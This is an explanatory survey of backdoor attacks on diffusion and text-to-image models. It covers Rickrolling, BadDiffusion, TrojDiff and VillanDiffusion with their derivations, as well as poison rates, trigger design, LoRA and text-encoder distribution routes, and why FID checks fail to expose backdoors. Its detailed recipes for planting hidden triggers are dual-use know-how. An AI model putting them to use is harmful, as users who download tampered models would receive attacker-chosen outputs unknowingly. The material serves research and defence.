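# Backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image generative models

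## What a backdoor in an image generator is

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. A backdoor in such a generator is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into it and that stays dormant until the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, built the earliest example for written prompts. They altered only the part of Stable Diffusion that reads the prompt. The altered model still produced boats on a lake when prompted for them. But when a Latin "o" in the prompt was replaced with the Cyrillic "о", which looks the same on screen but has a different character code, the model produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Neither proofreading that prompt nor testing the model on ordinary prompts would reveal the backdoor.

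Four conditions together define a backdoor:

- (a) someone deliberately changed the model's weights or its training data;
- (b) a trigger in the input activates the behaviour;
- (c) the output is one that this person chose;
- (d) on other inputs the model looks normal.

Researchers who build such attacks treat nearly the same conditions as the attacker's goals. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) write in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* that the attacker wants "high utility", meaning that the model performs like a clean one while the backdoor is inactive, and "high specificity", meaning that it shows the designated behaviour once the trigger appears. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes backdoor poisoning more narrowly, as making a model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger. That description fits the image classifiers for which researchers first built backdoors, but a generator assigns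 no classes, so condition (c) has to cover whatever an attacker might want in a picture. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists five kinds of target, including a fixed image, a swapped object and an added style.

Condition (a) requires intent but not malice. Struppek and colleagues also used their procedure to make a text encoder treat words associated with nudity as blank. The words act as triggers, the researchers chose the result, and other prompts work much as before. This meets all four conditions for a backdoor, even though its purpose is to make the generator safer.

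Condition (d) is the most doubtful of the four. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied a text encoder with a backdoor that makes pictures black and white whenever the character "6" appears in the prompt. When they requested a black and white photo of a cat without the trigger, the picture came out in colour. The backdoor had damaged the encoder's handling of the style it was meant to produce. Chen and Zhu measured how far the encoder's output had drifted from that of a clean encoder on trigger-free prompts. For the black-and-white backdoor, the drift was on average 9.4 times as large on prompts close to the target as on unrelated ones; for a backdoor whose target was a dog, the ratio was 1.5. Standard quality checks miss this damage because they average over thousands of general captions, few of which come near the target.

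Research on backdoors in diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, began in late 2022 with papers by Struppek and colleagues in November and Chou and colleagues in December. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) had already planted backdoors in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, in *BAAAN*.

### What does not count as a backdoor

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, gets an unwanted picture out of a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, Truong, Dang and Le (2024) distinguish it from a backdoor by whether the attacker can modify the model's parameters. An attacker who cannot modify them can still craft inputs that lead to sensitive content. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), another survey, also treats backdoors and jailbreaks as separate threats. Their effects can look alike, however.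 Struppek and colleagues took their idea from an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character can bias the images an unmodified model produces. A Cyrillic letter that changes a picture is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless somebody is known to have planted the association.

General sabotage, which NIST calls availability poisoning, does not meet condition (b). The attacker corrupts training data so that the model gets worse on everything. This involves no trigger, and the owner can usually detect the damage from ordinary performance figures, which a successful backdoor barely changes. NIST also lists targeted poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's output on a few particular inputs. This is closer to a backdoor, but the attacker has no feature to add to other inputs at will.

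A model file that runs malicious code when it loads is a different problem from a backdoor in an image generator, because the harm comes from the code rather than the generated images. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws that allow this in a widely used library for running diffusion models. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0 on May 1.

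### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise from them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) introduced DDPM, the version Chou and colleagues attacked, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*.

It starts with a forward process that involves no learning. Take a real image x_0 and add a little Gaussian noise to it, then a little more, for T steps. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000, with a noise variance β_t that rises in a straight line from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. One need not go through the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

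x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a sample of standard Gaussian noise with the same dimensions as the image, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, which falls from almost 1 to almost 0. On this schedule, the image has a weight of roughly 0.28 at step 500 and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At step 1000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so the result is almost entirely noise.

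Training teaches a network, the denoiser ε_θ, to undo this. Each training step draws an image, a random t and a noise sample ε, and mixes them by the formula above. The denoiser receives the mixture x_t and the number t, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, steps and noise samples:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Generation runs the other way. It begins with x_T, a fresh sample of pure noise with no image behind it, and repeats the following for t = T down to 1:

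x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

where α_t = 1 − β_t. The square bracket removes a portion of the noise that the denoiser predicts. The last term puts a small amount of new noise z back in, except at the final step. A rule of this kind is a sampler. Others exist: DDIM, for instance, works with the same trained denoiser and skips steps, which makes it faster at some cost in quality.

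The loss trains the denoiser to reproduce whatever relation between noisy inputs and noise the training examples contain, whether or not it leads to sensible pictures. An attacker who controls training can therefore keep the normal relation and add a second one that leads from noise with a mark in it to a picture of the attacker's choice. Chou and colleagues did this with a model of human faces. The model still generated faces from ordinary noise, but when a pattern of eyeglasses was added to the noise, the same sampling code produced one particular picture of a cat. The starting noise is thus one place where a trigger can enter, even in a model that takes no text.

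### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image system needs a way to steer denoising with words. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

The prompt is the first entry point and the most exposed. Struppek and colleagues point to online tools that offer to improve a prompt by swapping or adding words, and such a tool could insert a trigger. The system then cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters that each have a number, and pads the list to a fixed length. This step treats the Latin and Cyrillic "o" as different symbols, although they look the same to a reader. A trigger can be an unusual character or ordinary text. The attacks that *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists include one triggered by an invisible character, one triggered by the harmless sentence "I like this photo."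 and one in which the words "beautiful dog" produce a zebra.

Next, a text encoder turns the tokens into vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. A text trigger is already in the system by this stage, and attacks differ in which component reacts to it. If the attacker has altered the encoder, it turns a triggered prompt into the vectors for a different prompt, and the clean denoiser generates an image of that other prompt.

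The vectors reach the denoiser through cross-attention. At several layers of the network, each location in the half-finished image yields a query vector, and each token yields a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key, the layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to that location. This is how the word "dog" affects the region where the dog will appear. Instead of changing the encoder, an attacker can alter the matrices that produce the keys and values, or other weights in the denoiser.

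Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on latents rather than pixels. A latent is a much smaller array into which an image autoencoder has learned to compress a picture, and the whole diffusion process takes place in that space. The starting noise is therefore a noisy latent, and a mark in it is a trigger, just as in the pixel version. If the user supplies a picture to edit or fill in, that picture can also carry a trigger, and Chou and colleagues include a trigger in the initial image among their attack cases. At the end, the autoencoder's decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in one pass, with no direct input from the user.

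Newer systems keep this outline but replace many of the parts. A transformer replaces the U-Net, the convolutional network that earlier models used as the denoiser. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading models now join text and image tokens into one sequence and run attention over all of it, so cross-attention is no longer a separate layer. In the Qwen-Image models that *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines, the transformer predicts a flow from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but generation still starts from pure noise and ends with a decoder. Text encoders have grown in size and number. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports two in SDXL, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. *Lens* (2026) uses a language model with 20 billion parameters as its encoder and puts a separate "Reasoner"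 in front, which rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts. Developers can replace the Reasoner without retraining anything else, so a tampered one could add a trigger after the user has finished typing.

Autoregressive models are a second family of generators, which *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) discusses alongside diffusion transformers. They produce an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, and have no starting noise to which an attacker could add a trigger. Backdoor research lags behind these developments in image generation. Chen and colleagues note that most attacks on text encoders have used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a single encoder, so the strongest evidence is about an old design.

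### Three attackers

An attacker's options depend mostly on which parts of the system the attacker can change. The most powerful attackers release a whole model or a component of one. Chou and colleagues imagine a user who downloads a model from a public repository, checks that its image quality matches the description and starts using it. The attacker behind that model could freely change the data, the loss and the weights, and could avoid most of the expense of training by fine-tuning a clean public model. Struppek and colleagues assume a less powerful attacker, who distributes only a text encoder, perhaps from a web address that resembles a trusted one, and knows nothing about the system in which the victim will install it. They planted a backdoor in about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. Extra text encoders do not seem to offer much protection. Chen and colleagues backdoored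 Stable Diffusion 3 by training small add-on weights amounting to less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters.

An attacker can also upload a small add-on without touching the base model, so checking where the base model came from doesn't protect users from this attack. Users of image generators share LoRA files, compact sets of weight changes that teach a model a new subject or style, on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where a popular file can reach hundreds of thousands of downloads. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a LoRA that works normally for the prompt "car" but produces a cat for "cool car". Gemini 2.5 Pro, used to evaluate the results, detected the attacker's target in up to 99.8% of images generated from prompts with the trigger. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the add-on had about 28 million parameters, compared with 860 million in the base model.

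The weakest attacker can only put images and captions on the web and hope that someone trains on them. This attacker does not choose the training loss or see the weights, and may not know whether the images ended up in a training set. But developers of large diffusion models gather data from many open sources, and NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

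After planting a backdoor, the attacker still needs the trigger to appear in an input. Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic because users often copy prompts from strangers, and because rewriting tools can insert rare strings that remain in the final prompt. If the trigger is a phrase like "cool car", the attacker can wait for users to type it.

### Four common measures

To test whether a backdoor works and whether the model otherwise looks normal, researchers mostly rely on these:

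- MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the pixels of a triggered image and those of the target image, so zero means an exact copy.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the mean and covariance of a set of generated images with those of real images, after a vision network has turned every image into a vector; lower is better.
- CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP assigns to an image and to a text, which may be the user's prompt or a description of the target.
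- ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of triggered images in which a judge, either an image classifier or a multimodal model such as GPT-4o, finds the target.

Many papers now use the success rate as their main measure, although Struppek and colleagues doubted from the start that it could easily describe what a backdoored generator does.

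## Triggers hidden in the starting noise

Diffusion models cannot be backdoored in the same way as image classifiers, where an attacker marks some training pictures and changes their labels so that the model learns to tie the mark to the wrong label. A denoiser's training examples do not pair a particular starting noise with a particular finished picture. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, give this as one reason why earlier attacks on GANs, which match a triggered input with a target output, do not transfer. To make marked noise turn into a chosen picture, an attacker has to supply a second path between the two, with training examples at every noise level along it.

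Chou and colleagues built such a path with BadDiffusion, and TrojDiff does it with different mathematics. Both attacks target models that take no prompt, and both require the attacker to control the training process, not just some of the data. Controlling training does not guarantee that the attacker can also get marked noise into a victim's sampler.

### BadDiffusion moves the origin

BadDiffusion adds a second forward process to the ordinary one and applies it only to the poisoned training examples. In this one the target image y fades out while another image r, which carries the trigger, fades in underneath the noise:

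x'_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The weights on y and r always add up to 1. The formula gives y at the start and r plus standard Gaussian noise at the end. (One line of the paper prints √(1 − ᾱ_t) as the weight on r, but the derivation in its appendix uses the weight shown here.)

Chou and colleagues make r by stamping the trigger g over part of an ordinary training picture x. If M is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, then r = M · g + (1 − M) · x. Because the picture changes from example to example while the trigger stays the same, the trigger is the only part of r that reliably goes with the target. At generation time, the attacker adds only the trigger to the starting noise.

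For example, suppose that a pixel is white in the target (y = 1) and dark grey in r (r = −0.5), on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. At the step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, a little over a third of the way through the usual 1,000-step schedule, √ᾱ_t = 0.5. The noisy pixel then has a mean of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 and a standard deviation of √0.75, or about 0.87. The same white pixel in a clean training image would have a mean of 0.5. The poisoned and clean pixels have the same standard deviation at every step, but as ᾱ_t goes to 0, the poisoned pixel's mean goes to −0.5 and the clean pixel's mean goes to 0.

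Subtracting r from both sides of the formula makes this plain:

x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

This is the ordinary forward process with y − r in place of the clean image. For the pixel above, y − r is 1.5, half of that is 0.75, and adding r back gives 0.25 as before. The attack is therefore ordinary diffusion with the origin moved from zero to r.

The victim's sampling code still measures from zero, however, and the BadDiffusion attacker does not get to change it. The denoiser's output has to make up the difference. Write δ_t for √(1 − ᾱ_t), the weight of the noise, and ρ_t for 1 − √α_t. Measured from r, the correct backward step is the usual one:

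x'_{t−1} − r = (1/√α_t) · [x'_t − r − (β_t/δ_t) · ε] + σ_t · z

Moving the r on the left over to the right, and collecting the terms in r, gives

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x'_t − ρ_t · r − (β_t/δ_t) · ε] + σ_t · z

What the victim's DDPM sampler actually computes is

x'_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x'_t − (β_t/δ_t) · ε_θ(x'_t, t)] + σ_t · z

The last two lines agree if the denoiser outputs

ε_θ(x'_t, t) = ε + (ρ_t δ_t/β_t) · r

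and this is the training target for poisoned examples. Their loss is the squared difference between the denoiser's output and this sum. Clean examples keep the ordinary loss, with ε alone as the target, and the attacker trains on a mixture of the two. The denoiser learns to count part of r as noise when the trigger is there, and the unmodified sampler then removes that part along with the real noise.

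For small β_t, the added term is about half of δ_t · r. Since β_t = 1 − α_t, the ratio ρ_t/β_t equals 1/(1 + √α_t), which stays between 0.500 and 0.503 on the usual schedule. In the one-pixel example, the added term is 0.5 × 0.87 × (−0.5), or roughly −0.22, so if the noise sample at that pixel is 1, the denoiser has to output 0.78.

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, reached the same coefficient from the defender's side by matching the amount of trigger that each forward step adds with the amount that the corresponding backward step must remove. At the noisiest steps, δ_t is almost 1, so the coefficient is almost exactly one half. This explains why Elijah, an earlier detection method, succeeded using 0.5 for the first denoising step, a value chosen by rule of thumb. However, the coefficient is specific to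 DDPM's sampling rule, and BadDiffusion works less well with faster samplers such as DDIM.

### TrojDiff changes the noise

Chen and colleagues leave the origin where it is and replace the noise. Wherever the ordinary forward process has ε, their "Trojan" process has γ · ε + μ:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (γ · ε + μ), where μ = (1 − γ) · g

Here g is the trigger image, x_0 comes from the attacker's chosen target, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness remains. At the last step, almost nothing of x_0 is left, and the result follows N(μ, γ²I), which is Gaussian noise with mean μ and standard deviation γ. Chen and colleagues chose this mixture because DDPM works with values scaled to roughly −1 to 1, and adding a trigger to full-strength noise would push them outside that range.

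TrojDiff sets γ = 0.6 for blended triggers, so the marked noise is 40% trigger and 60% ordinary noise. For the same pixel, with x_0 = 1 and g = −0.5, μ is −0.2. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the mean is 0.5 + 0.87 × (−0.2), or about 0.33, and the standard deviation is 0.52. By the end of the noising process, the mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. This marked noise is off-centre, like BadDiffusion's, but it is also narrower than ordinary noise, while BadDiffusion's has the same width as ordinary noise.

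The formula above jumps straight from x_0 to step t. To work out a backward step, Chen and colleagues also needed the forward process one step at a time, and for that they had to know how much of μ each step should add. They call this amount k_t:

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + k_t · μ + √(1 − α_t) · γ · ε

Each step shrinks everything that came before it by √α_t, including the μ that earlier steps put in. For the total to come out right, the amounts must satisfy

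k_t + √α_t · k_{t−1} + √(α_t α_{t−1}) · k_{t−2} + … + √(α_t … α_2) · k_1 = √(1 − ᾱ_t)

At t = 1 this gives k_1 = √(1 − ᾱ_1), which is 0.01 on the usual schedule, and each later value follows from the ones before. Chen and colleagues computed the values numerically and wrote that they could not get an analytic solution, but there is a short one. Everything on the left after k_t is √α_t times the same sum one step earlier, so k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − √α_t · √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}).

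The trigger can take two forms. A blended trigger is a whole picture mixed faintly into all of the noise. The experiments used a picture of Hello Kitty. A patch trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner, a tenth as wide as the image. The same formulas cover the patch if g is an all-white image and γ is 0.1 inside the square and 1 outside it, which leaves the noise outside unchanged.

TrojDiff also goes beyond the single fixed picture that BadDiffusion produces. Chen and colleagues tested three targets:

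- a class that the model already knows, such as horses for a model of everyday objects and animals;
- a class from outside its training data, for which they used handwritten eights;
- one particular image, a picture of Mickey Mouse.

If the target class is already in the training data, the attacker needs no new images. To target horses, for example, the attacker uses each horse image in a training batch twice, once with ordinary noise and once with noise containing the trigger. The handwritten eights were not in the training data, so Chen and colleagues loaded a second batch of target images, half the size of the clean batch, at every training step.

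The most important difference from BadDiffusion is what the denoiser learns. TrojDiff's training target is plain ε, even on marked examples, so the denoiser estimates only the random part of the noise and the sampler subtracts the trigger. Chen and colleagues define a separate Trojan sampling rule that removes √(1 − ᾱ_t) · μ when it estimates the clean image, adds a correction that depends on k_t, and scales the variance of the fresh noise by γ². They derive versions of this rule for DDPM and DDIM, and both use the same trained weights.

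In BadDiffusion, the weights contain everything the backdoor needs apart from the trigger, whereas in TrojDiff the attacker also has to run different sampling code. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) draw the same contrast in *VillanDiffusion*, their follow-up to BadDiffusion, saying that TrojDiff assumes access to the sampler and BadDiffusion does not. TrojDiff therefore does not fit neatly under condition (b) of the definition, which requires a trigger in the input to activate the behaviour. It still seems fair to call TrojDiff a backdoor, because the weights hold a deliberate association between marked noise and the target. But the success rates that Chen and colleagues report do not cover a victim who runs ordinary sampling code on marked noise.

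### Why a denoiser picks up the mark

Both attacks rely on the denoiser treating a pattern in the noise as information. In *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) studied this tendency without planting a backdoor. They point out that a denoiser can lower its error either by recognising the image and inferring that the rest is noise, or by recognising regularities in the noise itself.

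To isolate the noise, they replaced the training images with random values, so the images contained nothing to learn. With truly random noise, the lowest average error any denoiser could reach in this set-up is about 0.184, and theirs reached 0.187. They then trained on noise from simple pseudorandom formulas, adjusted so that individual values still followed a Gaussian distribution. The error could now fall below 0.184, but it rose above that level when they tested those models on ordinary noise. Shuffling the pseudorandom values, which changes only their order, removed most of the advantage, showing that the denoisers had learned the pattern.

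Some of this carried over to generation, where models trained on patterned noise produced better digits when the starting noise came from the same source. Deng and colleagues interpret TrojDiff in the same way. Training repeatedly pairs the trigger with target images, so the trigger becomes a cue for them. This interpretation makes it less surprising that these attacks work, but it is based on Chen and colleagues' results, not a new test of backdoors, and Deng and colleagues' own experiments used small models and low-resolution images.

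It also fits what Chen and colleagues found when they varied γ. Success was highest at 0.6. At 0.9 the trigger is faint, and the success rate for horses fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM. They suspect that marked and ordinary noise overlap too much for the model to tell them apart. That can't be a hard limit, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, enough in principle to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.9 from 1 easily. Perhaps the network does not learn to do so reliably. At 0.3 the trigger was strong enough to leave traces in the finished pictures.

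The patch needs some randomness too. When Chen and colleagues made the square completely white by setting γ to 0 inside it, a grey patch kept appearing in the corner of the output, and the error for the Mickey Mouse target on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024. A denoiser cannot produce varied output from pixels that never vary. Allowing 10% noise in the square was enough to fix this.

### How much poison and training the attacks need

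For most of their tests, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public DDPM for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs. They used two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide, and five targets, including a shoe and a hat. For each combination, they generated 10,000 images from noise marked with the trigger and compared them with the target. They conclude that a poison rate of 5% is enough for most pairs of trigger and target.

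The detailed results support a weaker claim. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures, averaged between 0.27 and 0.65 at a 5% poison rate, depending on the pair. At 10% it was above 0.9 for all ten pairs. An average of 0.65 could mean that every output is a rough hat, or that some outputs are perfect hats and others don't look like hats.

A later retest suggests the second reading. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) ran VillanDiffusion with the stop sign and the hat, and counted how many images matched the target. At a 5% poison rate 38% did, and at 10% it was 96%. The average pixel error at 5% was 0.083, close to the 0.080 that Chou and colleagues reported for the same pair with BadDiffusion, so the earlier average probably also combines images that matched the target with images that didn't.

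The threshold depends on the trigger as well. Before planting anything, Truong and Le searched for a faint pattern that already nudges the clean model's output towards the target, and then used that pattern as the trigger. With it, they needed far less poison:

| Poison rate | BadDiffusion, average SSIM over ten pairs | VillanDiffusion, success rate | TooBad, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 0% | 93% |
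| 5% | 0.27 to 0.65 | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.92 to 0.99 | 96% | 99% |

Even at a 0.2% poisoning rate, the optimised trigger worked 68% of the time. These percentages can't be used to estimate how many poisoned images someone would have to add to a public dataset, because in all three attacks the attacker also changes the training loss.

A low poison rate matters less if training goes on for longer. When Chou and colleagues trained a model from scratch for 400 epochs, with a grey box as the trigger and 5% of the data poisoned, it reproduced the target image of a hat almost perfectly. The fine-tuned model had reached an SSIM of only 0.31 with the same trigger and target. However, the model trained from scratch produced worse ordinary images, with an FID of 18.0 against 8.5 for the fine-tuned model.

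Chou and colleagues also report that 10 epochs of fine-tuning, or about 3,900 training steps, are sometimes enough to implant the backdoor. That overstates the result for their example, the hat at a 20% poison rate, where SSIM was 0.61 after 10 epochs and 0.97 after 20. At a 50% poison rate, SSIM did reach 0.996 after 10 epochs. Trigger size also mattered, at least for the plain grey box. Widening the box to 18 pixels raised the hat's SSIM from 0.31 to 0.94, and shrinking it to 4 pixels lowered SSIM to 0.03. The stop sign showed no such steady trend.

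Larger images needed a higher poison rate. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256×256 face photographs, with the eyeglasses as trigger and the cat as target. A 20% poison rate cut the error from the clean model's 0.385 to 0.003, and a 50% rate cut it to 0.00002. With the grey box as trigger and the hat as target, the error was still 0.066 at 20% and fell to 0.001 at 30%.

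TrojDiff seems to need longer training, though its targets, classes of varied pictures, are also harder to learn than one fixed image. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for 100,000 steps. In a test with horses as the target, the attack still failed completely after 20,000 steps but succeeded 85.9% of the time after 50,000.

On CelebA, with faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the known class that Chen and colleagues targeted was smiling faces with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth. The success rate was 96.9% with the blended trigger and 92.4% with the patch. The classifier used to measure this is only 80.2% accurate on CelebA and correctly labels 89.6% of real test photographs from the target class, so the generated faces score higher than real ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model produces faces close to its training data, but it could equally be that the generated faces show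 the three attributes more obviously. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 90.1% of images generated with the blended trigger as horses, about the same as the 90.0% for real horse pictures, but only 79.3% of those generated with the patch.

The classifier for the outside class is much more accurate, at 99.6% on handwritten digits. On CelebA, it classified more than 98% of the triggered images as eights, whichever trigger and sampler Chen and colleagues used. The generated eights were slightly worse than real ones by a stricter measure, the share of images that fall within the range of the real training eights. That share was 71% to 73% with DDPM and 63% to 69% with DDIM, compared with 77% for real test images. When the target was a single image, the average error was about 0.0001 with DDPM and 0.0004 with DDIM, too small to see.

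### Why a good FID does not show that a model is clean

Checking a downloaded model's FID seldom exposes these backdoors. On CelebA-HQ, the clean model had an FID of 8.43, while the model backdoored with the eyeglasses trigger at a 50% poison rate had 7.51 (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, the clean model scored 14.83, and the models with a 5% poison rate scored between 8.1 and 9.9.

The main reason is that FID measures images made from ordinary noise, which practically never contains the trigger. Suppose a trigger adds 0.5 to every value in a 14-by-14 patch with three colour channels, or 588 values in total. In ordinary noise, the sum of those values averages 0, with a standard deviation of √588, or about 24. The trigger raises the average to 294. Ordinary noise would have to be six standard deviations above its mean to reach even half of that, which happens less than once in a billion tries.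 A user who generates 10,000 images to compute an FID will therefore not activate the backdoor by chance. With a 4-by-4 patch, ordinary noise would reach the halfway point about 4% of the time. A trigger that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary noise, which may be part of the reason the 4-pixel grey box worked so badly.

Truong and Le note that a badly trained backdoor can produce the target without any trigger. But FID compares whole sets of images, so a few cats among 10,000 faces would hardly change it. Adding more quality scores does not help detect the backdoor if they too are computed only on images generated from ordinary noise. Chen and colleagues measured precision and recall, which separate the realism of the images from their variety, and both stayed close to the clean model's values.

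Chou and colleagues compared their backdoored models with the model as downloaded, and further training alone can change FID, so the improvement in FID is not evidence that poisoning makes a generator better, either. They also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model on clean data only and report that its FID improved, but the number they print, 28.59, is worse than the 14.83 they started from and looks like a misprint.

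Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they also fine-tuned a model without a backdoor. Their downloaded CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 3.18, which rose to 4.60 after ordinary fine-tuning and to between 4.59 and 4.81 after fine-tuning with a backdoor. The backdoor therefore added at most 0.21 to the 1.42 increase from ordinary fine-tuning. They trace the rise to the public training code, which produces an FID of about 5.23 when used to train a model from scratch, so the downloaded model was unusually good to begin with. A user cannot tell from an FID of 4.7 whether the fine-tuning added a backdoor.

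FID can expose a clumsy attack. When Chou and colleagues poisoned 90% of the CIFAR-10 data with the grey box trigger, FID rose above 50 for some targets. But an attacker can compute FID before publishing the model and choose a lower poison rate. FID also has little to do with the backdoor itself. When Chou and colleagues took a model with a working hat backdoor and clipped its estimate of the image to the valid pixel range at every sampling step, the hat no longer appeared properly, but FID only changed from 8.89 to 8.90.

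## Samplers, input images and who controls the noise

The extra term that BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to output works with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step. Many faster samplers, including DDIM in its usual setting, add no noise, so the target picture does not appear. An attacker can fix this by training with a different term. It is harder to explain how the trigger would get into a victim's noise.

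### Why the sampler matters

At each step, the sampler subtracts a multiple of the denoiser's output from the noisy picture. For DDPM the multiplier is about β_t/δ_t, where δ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) is the weight of the noise. DDPM removes more noise than the step requires and then adds some back. A deterministic sampler adds none back, so its multiplier is only about half as large, or β_t/(2δ_t), when the steps are small.

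The forward process determines how much of the trigger image r must be removed at each step, whichever sampler the victim runs. If the sampler subtracts half as much of the denoiser's output, that output must contain twice as much of r. BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to add about half of δ_t · r to its noise estimate, but a deterministic sampler needs all of δ_t · r.

In the earlier one-pixel example, r was −0.5 and δ_t was 0.87, so BadDiffusion's term was −0.22. The correct term for DDIM is −0.43. If the noise sample at that pixel is 1, the denoiser should output 0.57 but has learned to output 0.78. Some of the trigger therefore remains in the image, and after a few steps the image no longer resembles anything in the poisoned training data.

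### VillanDiffusion

In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues derive the term for a general forward process:

x'_t = α̂(t) · y + ρ̂(t) · r + β̂(t) · ε

The content schedule α̂ sets how much of the target y remains, the trigger schedule ρ̂ sets how much of r has been added, and β̂ is the noise schedule. BadDiffusion is the case where these are √ᾱ_t, 1 − √ᾱ_t and √(1 − ᾱ_t). The general form also covers score-based models such as NCSN, which keep the image at full strength (α̂ stays at 1) and add noise until it drowns the image out.

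The derivation starts with a single forward step, x'_t = k_t · x'_{t−1} + h_t · r + w_t · ε. The schedules determine all three coefficients. For example, k_t = α̂(t)/α̂(t−1) and h_t = ρ̂(t) − k_t · ρ̂(t−1). Bayes' rule turns this into a backward step, in which r has some coefficient H(t) and the noise estimate has a coefficient −G(t)². Chou and colleagues then treat the steps as a continuous process. Many backward processes, with different amounts of fresh noise, produce the same distribution of pictures at every moment. A number ζ selects one of them: 1 for a random sampler like DDPM and 0 for a deterministic one. The denoiser's training target becomes

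ε − [2H(t) / ((1 + ζ) · G(t)²)] · r

With BadDiffusion's schedules and ζ = 1, this is the target used in BadDiffusion. Setting ζ = 0 doubles the term in r, which is necessary by the argument above.

Chou and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with the stop sign as trigger, the hat as target and a 20% poison rate. DDIM has a setting η that controls how much fresh noise it adds, from none at 0 to about as much as DDPM at 1. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) between the triggered images and the hat. A clean model's MSE is about 0.24.

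| DDIM randomness η | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion (ζ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.00004 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1.0 | 0.019 | 0.146 |

At η = 0, BadDiffusion does hardly better than a model with no backdoor, while VillanDiffusion reproduces the hat almost exactly. At η = 1 the order reverses. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two settings, but the measurements agree with the theory.) For small steps, the algebra gives a required term of about δ_t · r/(1 + η²), and BadDiffusion is more sensitive to errors in this term. It fails completely at η = 0.8, where its term is only about 18% too small, while VillanDiffusion still produces the hat at η = 0.4, where its term is about 16% too large.

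The deterministic version also works with other deterministic samplers. With UniPC, DPM-Solver and PNDM, VillanDiffusion's error was 0.0001 or less, compared with about 0.235 for BadDiffusion. Backdoors remain stable only across samplers of the same family, although *Backdoor Sentinel* cites VillanDiffusion as showing stability across samplers without that restriction. The DDPM results that Chou and colleagues plot beside the others come from separately trained BadDiffusion models. A single trigger cannot work well with both deterministic and stochastic samplers, because the denoiser would have to produce two different outputs for the same noisy image. An attacker could perhaps plant two triggers, one for each family.

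Other kinds of model were harder to backdoor. For a latent diffusion model of faces, Chou and colleagues report success with the stop sign and the hat at a 70% poison rate. For NCSN, they had to add training examples that showed the trigger without a photograph around it. When these examples amounted to 70% of the original dataset, the attack worked about 70% of the time, and FID rose by 12.7%.

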